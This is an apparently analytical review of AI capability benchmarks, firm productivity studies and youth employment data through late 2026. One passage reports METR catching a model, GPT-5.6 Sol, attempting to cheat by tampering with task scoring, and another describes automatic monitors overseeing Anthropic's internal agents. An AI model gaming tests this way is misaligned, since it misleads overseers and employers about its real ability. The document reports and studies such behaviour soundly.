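The hardest published problems for such tests include Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the new model, close to the 97.6% on Epoch's corrected version. The two years' scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch cut the original 50 problems to 43 in June 2026, in an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original problems impossible, a model as good as Astra would have scored far more than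 5%.

This shows that a model can solve very hard problems, but the people who set them already knew the answers. A proof of something nobody had proved before would be better evidence of originality. OpenAI says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems, and it announced two further results about the gaps between prime numbers when it launched the model.

In October 2026 OpenAI also published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A successful check makes a wrong step very unlikely, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and these remain the company's claims until independent mathematicians have reviewed them.

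A single new, correct proof by a machine would refute the claim that machines can't originate anything, at least if originating means producing a proof that no person had thought of. The proof would count even though people built the machine and chose the problem, just as a doctoral student deserves credit for solving a problem that a supervisor suggested. Deciding which problems are worth solving is a different ability, and tests that supply the problems don't measure it.

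### Learning from less, and learning on the job

People learn language from far fewer words than models do. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1, one of the models in the Turing tests, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears about 88 million by age twelve, less than a hundred-thousandth as many.

This comparison is unfair to both sides. The child also learns by looking and touching, and evolution has prepared her brain for the task, while the model learns law and programming as well as a language. Still, the difference is enormous. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Elisa Freschi argues that the easiest explanation is that babies recognise patterns, whereas models learn through large amounts of data.

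Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 count against this explanation, because the model worked out new rules in fewer actions than people needed. Training may do for a model what evolution and childhood together do for a person, producing a quick learner through a very wasteful process. The waste still matters where data are scarce, as in a trade with few written records.

A quick learner also needs to keep what it learns, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why language models mostly don't. A model's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that control how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Training on something new changes those weights and can destroy old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore train models in large batches before release, and telling a model that it did well doesn't change its weights. The brain avoids the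 problem partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in fairly separate groups of cells, while the cortex changes slowly.

Predictions differed on how soon machines would overcome this. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that it was a major obstacle. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

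With Astra, OpenAI offered something closer to a notebook. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Earlier models in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, summarised their work when the window filled up and could lose details such as why a repair had failed. OpenAI says Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier ones.

Such notes could help a model answer many of the memory questions that Hendrycks and colleagues ask, such as what was on a shopping list. But they regard long contexts and external search as ways of compensating for a missing memory, so it isn't clear how many points a model with notes should get. They also doubt that long contexts would be enough for tasks that build up over days or weeks. Anthropic's 30-hour proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is some evidence of progress on long tasks, though 30 hours is much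 shorter than a year in a job.

Notes preserve facts better than skill. An editor who has worked with a novelist for ten years knows which odd sentences to leave alone, but she could not write down most of what she knows.

### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* that appeared in February, answered yes. Their argument is roughly this:

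1. General intelligence means doing well at many kinds of mental task.
2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task or a human way of thinking.
3. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. By that standard, current language models do at least as well as many people whom we call generally intelligent.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

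Erika Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they consider in a summary for the University of California. The lowest is adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The next includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. They think the best models have reached the first two levels.

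In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models alike. He says that we know how models work, because people designed them to predict the next token, and that we can explain their behaviour by this mechanism without assuming that they are intelligent. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully explain its behaviour.

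This condition is too strict for a materialist. If neuroscientists one day explain the brain completely, a known mechanism will account for everything people do, but people will still be intelligent. Vannacci could reply that people are the standard from which we get the concept of intelligence. That may be why we needn't prove that people are intelligent, but it doesn't explain why a known mechanism should disqualify anything else. Knowing that a network learned to predict tokens also doesn't tell us what it does internally to predict them well.

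The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the Daily Nous discussion. Like Block, he argues that an enormous look-up table could give the right answers without being intelligent. He adds that what an answer shows depends on how it was produced. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that the shop may be selling convincing imitations. Maudlin's objection is a good reason to distrust a model's answers to questions that resemble its training data, but a weaker reason to distrust its results on unfamiliar games.

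Some of the disagreement is about what "general intelligence" means, and would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results. Chen and colleagues agree that language models don't form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. Another commenter, Will Conner, suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes. Under either definition, the missing ability matters to an employer who needs a manager to notice problems without being told.

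The dispute about bodies is also partly about definitions. Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require movement, because Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story replies that they defined AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that some of those tasks involve controlling a body.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of only 57% in October 2025, a few months before Chen and colleagues declared that human-level intelligence had arrived. Both groups could be right about what the models do, because Hendrycks and colleagues require all ten abilities, while Chen and colleagues allow gaps. AGI Society notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no definition when he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Without a definition, further tests can't show whether he was right.

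Other disagreements are about facts. Chen and colleagues say that false statements don't disqualify a model, since people have false memories too. A commenter on Daily Nous answers that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge is weak, whereas a model's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers can test this by asking people and models how sure they are of each answer, then comparing their confidence with how often they are right. The result would matter to anyone who buys a machine's report, because buyers who can't tell which figures are doubtful have to check them all.

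## Tests of AI on work that people are paid for

Employers pay for finished work, such as a sales forecast or a set of drawings. A model that does well on separate abilities, such as reasoning and memory, may still fail to combine them into work an employer can use. Several groups have therefore given AI systems tasks from paid work and compared the results with what professionals produced. In February 2026 the best score was 74% on one of these tests and 4% on another.

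### Office tasks judged blind

The higher score comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in September 2025. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, for a total of 44 across the nine sectors. An occupation counted as mainly digital if the model GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with frequent and important tasks weighing more. This classification seems generous, since it included registered nurses. GDPval tests only the part of a nurse's job that can be done on a computer.

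Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and supplied a finished version of each. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The AI receives the client's request and a price list, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and delivers an Excel file.

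For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with the human's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The professionals could sometimes guess the source anyway, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok's answers occasionally contained the name Grok.

Experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at GDPval's release, as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). Patwardhan and colleagues also gave roughly 74% for the top model when they presented *GDPval* at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

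A model as good as the professionals would score slightly more than the 50% that people often treat as equality, because the score counts ties as well as wins. If 14% of comparisons were ties, a second professional exactly as good as the first would win 43%, lose 43% and score 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore probably a little below the professionals, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which won more than twice as often as it lost, was above them on these tasks.

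OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 don't include a GDPval score. The closest substitute is a variant of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to Brand and Burnham, this variant uses an AI model to compare the work of other AI models. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Elo scale used in chess ratings. On the usual form of that scale, the judging model would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra may have stopped too soon, since it took an average of 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. The variant contains no human work, so it can't show how either model compares with a professional.

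A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are, because a report with an ugly table and a report with a dangerous error each count as one loss. In the first round, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and some of these problems were easy to fix. When the researchers told it to check its files carefully and view them as images, it inspected its work in 97% of cases, up from 15%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

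Axios also reported that models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. At that speed, a seven-hour task takes about four minutes. But a person has to check the result, and if that takes as long as the grading did, the whole job takes more than an hour, which is less than seven times faster than a person doing the task alone.

### Complete freelance projects

The lower score comes from the Remote Labor Index, on which the best model later reached 41.3%. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the work and the freelancer's finished work. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. In one of the longest projects that the researchers have made public, a freelancer spent 60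 hours building a 3D model of some earbuds from photographs and making five animations of their features.

For each project, three evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it fulfils the brief as well as the freelancer's does. In the first round they agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex. Evaluators spent only about eleven minutes on each project, so they may have missed faults that a client would discover later.

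The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork. The researchers excluded tutoring and project management because these require contact with clients or colleagues. Leaving them out probably makes AI look better at remote work as a whole than it is. The researchers also excluded some programming, such as back-end development (work on the parts of a website that users don't see), because evaluators couldn't easily inspect the results in a browser. This probably makes AI look worse than it is, since programming is one of the things models do best.

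In October 2025 much of the AI's work was unusable. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the deliverables, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted files in 18%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those projects, or 1.2% of the $143,991 they earned for all of them, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs.

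Scores have risen quickly since then:

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% or 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Best model | 41.3% |

The two figures for Fable 5, 16.1% and 15.8%, come from different counts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% on 6 July. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, so 16.1% means 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test's official ranking, later gave 15.8%. This matches 38 successes out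 of 240, as would happen if evaluators had gone on to score the missing projects and passed three. The difference doesn't matter much, since even 14.6% was well above any earlier model's score.

Some of the progress came from giving the models more time and better tools. According to Brand and Burnham, models in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. The new set-up can't explain most of the progress, because GPT-5.5 had it too and scored only 6.3%.

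The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Even $150 is less than the $200 that a typical project cost, so when Fable 5 succeeded, it was often cheaper than the freelancer. But a client who doesn't know in advance which projects will succeed has to pay for the failures too. At a success rate of 15.8%, she would pay for more than six attempts per success. If each attempt cost $100, a success would cost about $630, nearly the same as the average price of hiring the freelancer, not counting the cost of having someone identify the successful attempt.

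### How 74% and 4% can both be true

An invented example shows how one model could have done well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index. Suppose a client rejects a whole job if any part is wrong, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others. The medical equipment quote might have three parts (prices, standards and layout), so the model would have a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of getting them all right. The earbuds job might have thirty parts, counting the shapes, materials and movements in five animations, so the chance would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

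| Chance of getting each part right | Quote with 3 parts | Earbuds with 30 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 21% |
| 97% | 91% | 40% |
| 99% | 97% | 74% |

A score on long projects can therefore stay close to zero and then rise sharply. When the chance of an error in each part falls from 10% to 3%, the chance of getting the quote right improves modestly, but the chance of getting the earbuds right rises from very low to 40%. Something like this may have happened on the Remote Labor Index between February and November 2026.

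Accumulating errors can't be the whole explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people needed for a project increased. If errors simply accumulated, and longer projects had more parts, success rates would fall. One possible reason they don't is that errors don't always accumulate. A model that opens its own floor plan and notices a missing wall can put the wall back, and the critic agent is there to catch such mistakes.

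Scores also depend on the kind of work tested. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, video, sound and 3D models. In July, the models still couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some code and digital art that would take a person hours. A model that succeeds on 80% of written tasks and 2% of multimedia tasks would score 72% on a test where 90% of the tasks are written and the rest are multimedia, but 6% on a test where only 5% are written. Both scores would be accurate for their tests, but neither would measure the share of all office work that the model can do.

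Both tests give the AI all the information it needs and nothing else, which makes the tasks easier. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, doesn't simplify its tasks this way. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours each. In one task, the AI has to decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The folder it searches also contains files about another client and the privacy laws of other countries. The best model scored 30% in February 2026, and Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5% on its first attempts.

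These tasks are shorter than GDPval's, and about nine in ten need only a written answer, yet the scores are lower. Clutter may be one reason. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when they received less context, so they seem to have difficulty working out what matters. But Mercor's experts also revised their tasks to make them harder for AI models. Opus 5's score of 43.5% therefore doesn't measure how much of a corporate lawyer's work it can do. It might do well on the routine tasks, which the test leaves out.

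### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to put tasks of different lengths on a single scale. Its method has four steps:

1. Skilled people do a set of mostly software tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs.
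4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put this horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figures measure how long the work takes a person; Opus 4.5 may complete or fail a five-hour task in a few minutes.

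Employers usually want better than a 50% chance of success, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required chance rises. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours then has even odds on a 16-hour task, 2 to 1 on an eight-hour task and 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on a four-hour task. Its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is 16 ÷ (16 + *t*).

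| Chance of success required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

Real curves vary in steepness, but METR's 80% horizons are also several times shorter than its 50% horizons, because length is only one of the things that make a task hard. A model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, so its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. If only length mattered, the model would complete every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and the two horizons would be the same.

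The horizon that matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. If a programmer can quickly test whether a fix works, a model that succeeds half the time is useful, because she can throw away the failures. But even a 99% success rate may be too low for a payroll that nobody will check before the money goes out.

In May 2026 METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate this length, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. METR has few tasks long enough for the best models to fail regularly, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. One extra success could therefore add many hours to the estimate.

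In June, METR (2026) detected cheating attempts more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up, and the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. Counting a task as a success when the model tampered with the scoring overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Either way, the cheating would give an employer reason to worry. OpenAI required METR to submit its report for approval because the company had shared confidential information.

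Time horizons suit software work better than work in general. The Center for AI Safety considered using them for the Remote Labor Index but decided against it, because the measure relies on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer, and the Center's own results contradict this.

### Research without a known answer

All these tests use tasks that a professional has already finished, or at least ones with a clear way to judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result.

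A test that only checked whether the code ran could have counted these projects as successes. Their failure suggests that writing working software and doing worthwhile research are different abilities, and it is some evidence against the idea that skill at well-defined tasks is almost enough for a research job. But two cases can't show how often agents fail. The original authors had also answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. For comparison, we would need to know how many attempts by other human researchers they would have rejected.

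### When a score can be trusted

A model can score higher on a test than its ability warrants if the test material was in its training data. This is called contamination, and Landgrebe and Smith complain that it has happened.

SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a problem from a real software project and runs automatic tests on the repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

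Faulty tests that reject correct work make a model look worse than it is. These audits are a reason to distrust a model's failures on SWE-bench Verified, including those a sceptic might cite, as well as its high scores.

The Remote Labor Index mostly avoids both problems. Human evaluators judge the work, so no automatic test can reject a correct answer. The researchers keep 230 of the 240 projects private and block websites where some of the finished work appears. They intended to score models only on the private projects, but the published scores all match whole numbers out of 240. Claude Opus 4.8's score of 8.33%, for example, is 20 out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. The ten public projects therefore seem to count. Memorising all ten would add only about four percentage points, so it can't explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

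GDPval is more exposed because the instructions and files for its 220 judged tasks are public, so developers can train models on similar work. OpenAI also has an interest in the results. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested later can look up what happened. APEX-Agents doesn't allow web access during the test, but all 480 of its tasks are public, which makes it the most exposed of the three. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished questions, so the agents are unlikely to have seen the answers.

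AI judges are faster and cheaper than human ones, but they can overrate AI work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its average agreed with human evaluators on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude. Someone who opens the model notices this at once, but the AI judge couldn't reliably use the software. APEX-Agents also relies on an AI judge, though checking a written answer against a list of facts is easier than inspecting a building design.

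None of these tests fully meets Landgrebe and Smith's demand for material that is both new and constantly changing. The Remote Labor Index shows that models can increasingly complete projects they have never seen, but the projects stay fixed while the AI works. In a real commission, the client may see the first draft of the earbuds and ask for them in green, or ask for headphones instead. Brand and Burnham think that even an AI with perfect scores would change how people work more than it would replace them, because someone would still have to decide what to ask for, tell the AI and check the result.

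## What happens when firms put AI to work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test a model on single pieces of work, each with a complete brief. In a firm, the same model has to work with old files, changing instructions and colleagues who must approve what it produces. Observing firms can therefore show how AI affects a whole job, but how firms use AI depends on more than what it can do. A firm may leave a capable model idle because it costs too much, a regulator forbids it or nobody has reorganised the office around it. Firms may also use a poor model because the chief executive insists on it.

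### A company that set out to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured as merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The company did not limit developers' use of AI tools, so He and colleagues treat their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

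The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI had multiplied output by 1.46 as of April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest came as she used it more.

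The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. A developer may use more AI because she is busy, rather than produce more because she uses AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers found an average increase of 22% over all the months since each developer started. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet started gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

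The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference. A test using only small, new projects would miss this difference.

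Reviewers took on much of the extra work. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

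### Why 180% more coding gave 30% more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Developers save their work in small batches called commits, and eventually package a finished version as a release. The further the researchers looked along this chain, the smaller the effect of AI was:

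| Stage | Output with AI tools, compared with output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

People often quote the 180% increase in commits (2.8 times as many) beside the 30% increase in releases, but only the commits figure includes agents that work without supervision. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%, still far more than the 30% for releases.

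A bottleneck would explain the gap. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes writing the code ten times faster, the release takes 73 hours, and the team can produce 37% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could produce only 43% more releases than without AI.

Demirer and colleagues use a formula that also allows code to make up for some human effort. Let *X* be the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage. If the two matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then

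output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 comes from their estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, neither input can replace the other at all. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. With *H* fixed, doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and multiplying the code by 2.8 raises output to 1.24. An unlimited amount of code would raise output only to 1.26.

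The formula describes the bottleneck but doesn't explain why people still do the later stages. Demirer told Eastwood that AI isn't good at some of that work. If so, the bottleneck is evidence that AI's abilities are limited. But a firm may also keep a person at some stage out of habit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI took over much of the reviewing within months, so people had been doing at least some of that work for reasons other than AI's inability to do it.

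Extra releases may also go unused, in which case firms earn little from them. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

### Whether using AI pays

Customers pay for finished products, so extra code can cost a firm money without bringing any in. He and colleagues found that monthly spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, which is still small compared with a salary. If a developer costs $12,000 a month and produces 21.2 pull requests, each costs about $566. If AI raises her output by 46% and her monthly cost by $856, each costs about $415. The firm saves money only if the extra changes are worth having, and this calculation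 leaves out the reviewers' time.

The gains from AI vary with the type of work. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites studies in which AI raised marketing output by 50%, software development productivity by 26% and customer support productivity by 14% to 15%. It reports the largest gains in structured work whose results are easy to monitor. A third of the organisations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce over the coming year, and almost half expected little or no change.

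### AI research at Anthropic

AI companies have the best access to their own models and employ people who know how to use them. If AI could already run a research department alone, it would probably do so there first.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

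People still gave the instructions and supervised, so "leads" doesn't mean that Claude ran a quarter of the research. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, and it acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings from internal messages and other work records. If those models overrate AI work, as the automatic judge for the Remote Labor Index did, they would push the figure up. To check, outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same records themselves.

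Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person.

Asking staff how much AI helps them isn't a good substitute for checking records. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February risk report, citing, among other things, its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

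Faster tasks haven't made the whole research process proportionally faster. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers its research significantly faster with AI, but doesn't yet believe it is twice as fast. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. This is one reason for the smaller overall gain, and it also appears in the other software studies.

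### Fewer jobs for the young

If AI were replacing people on a large scale, payroll records should show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could do or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

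Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the gap the researchers report. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and it was concentrated in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI rather than work on them with it.

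Several other things could have caused the gap. Higher interest rates hit technology firms hard, and remote work may have made it easier to hire elsewhere. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their findings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap remains when they allow for these factors and leave out technology firms. It shrinks when they account for education. Something else may be hurting graduates, or AI may affect them most because it is good at what they learned from textbooks. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

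Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the diagnosis flawed, and the researchers who made it have conceded part of the case against it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates their results every month, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and other factors probably caused most of the earlier decline.

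Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among new American graduates in the summer of 2026. They also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even after counting graduates who had stopped looking but still wanted a job. This doesn't contradict the payroll figures, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop still counts as employed, just not in an exposed occupation.

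For the same reason, asking people whether they have lost a job to AI will miss some of the effect. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had. People whom a firm would have hired if it weren't using AI have no way of knowing that they missed out on a job.

### Evidence from the autumn of 2026

The dashboard's October update shows that the decline continued. Over the past year, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 5.4% for women aged 22 to 25 and 3.1% for men of that age. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, the youngest had the largest employment gains.

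In Germany, the ifo Institute reported a similar pattern on 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026), the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, between mid-2022 and early 2026. Yet total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%, while it fell by 6.4% in the least exposed ones. If AI were replacing people generally, the opposite should have happened.

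Results from elsewhere are mixed. Eurofound, an agency of the European Union, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the bloc. According to its figures, given in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), the share of workers who were newly hired fell between 2022 and 2025 from 17.9% to 15.9% among young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% among those aged 30 to 49, a slightly larger proportional fall for the older group. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that in Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI seems more able to take over (from 3.2% to 3%).

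A French indicator suggests that experienced workers may be affected next. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, an extra ten percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch, compared with other jobs in the same sector. The shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for beginners' jobs. Vacancies can fall well before employment does, because firms can cut staff by not replacing people who leave. But this indicator doesn't isolate the effect of AI either.

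### What employment can tell us about ability

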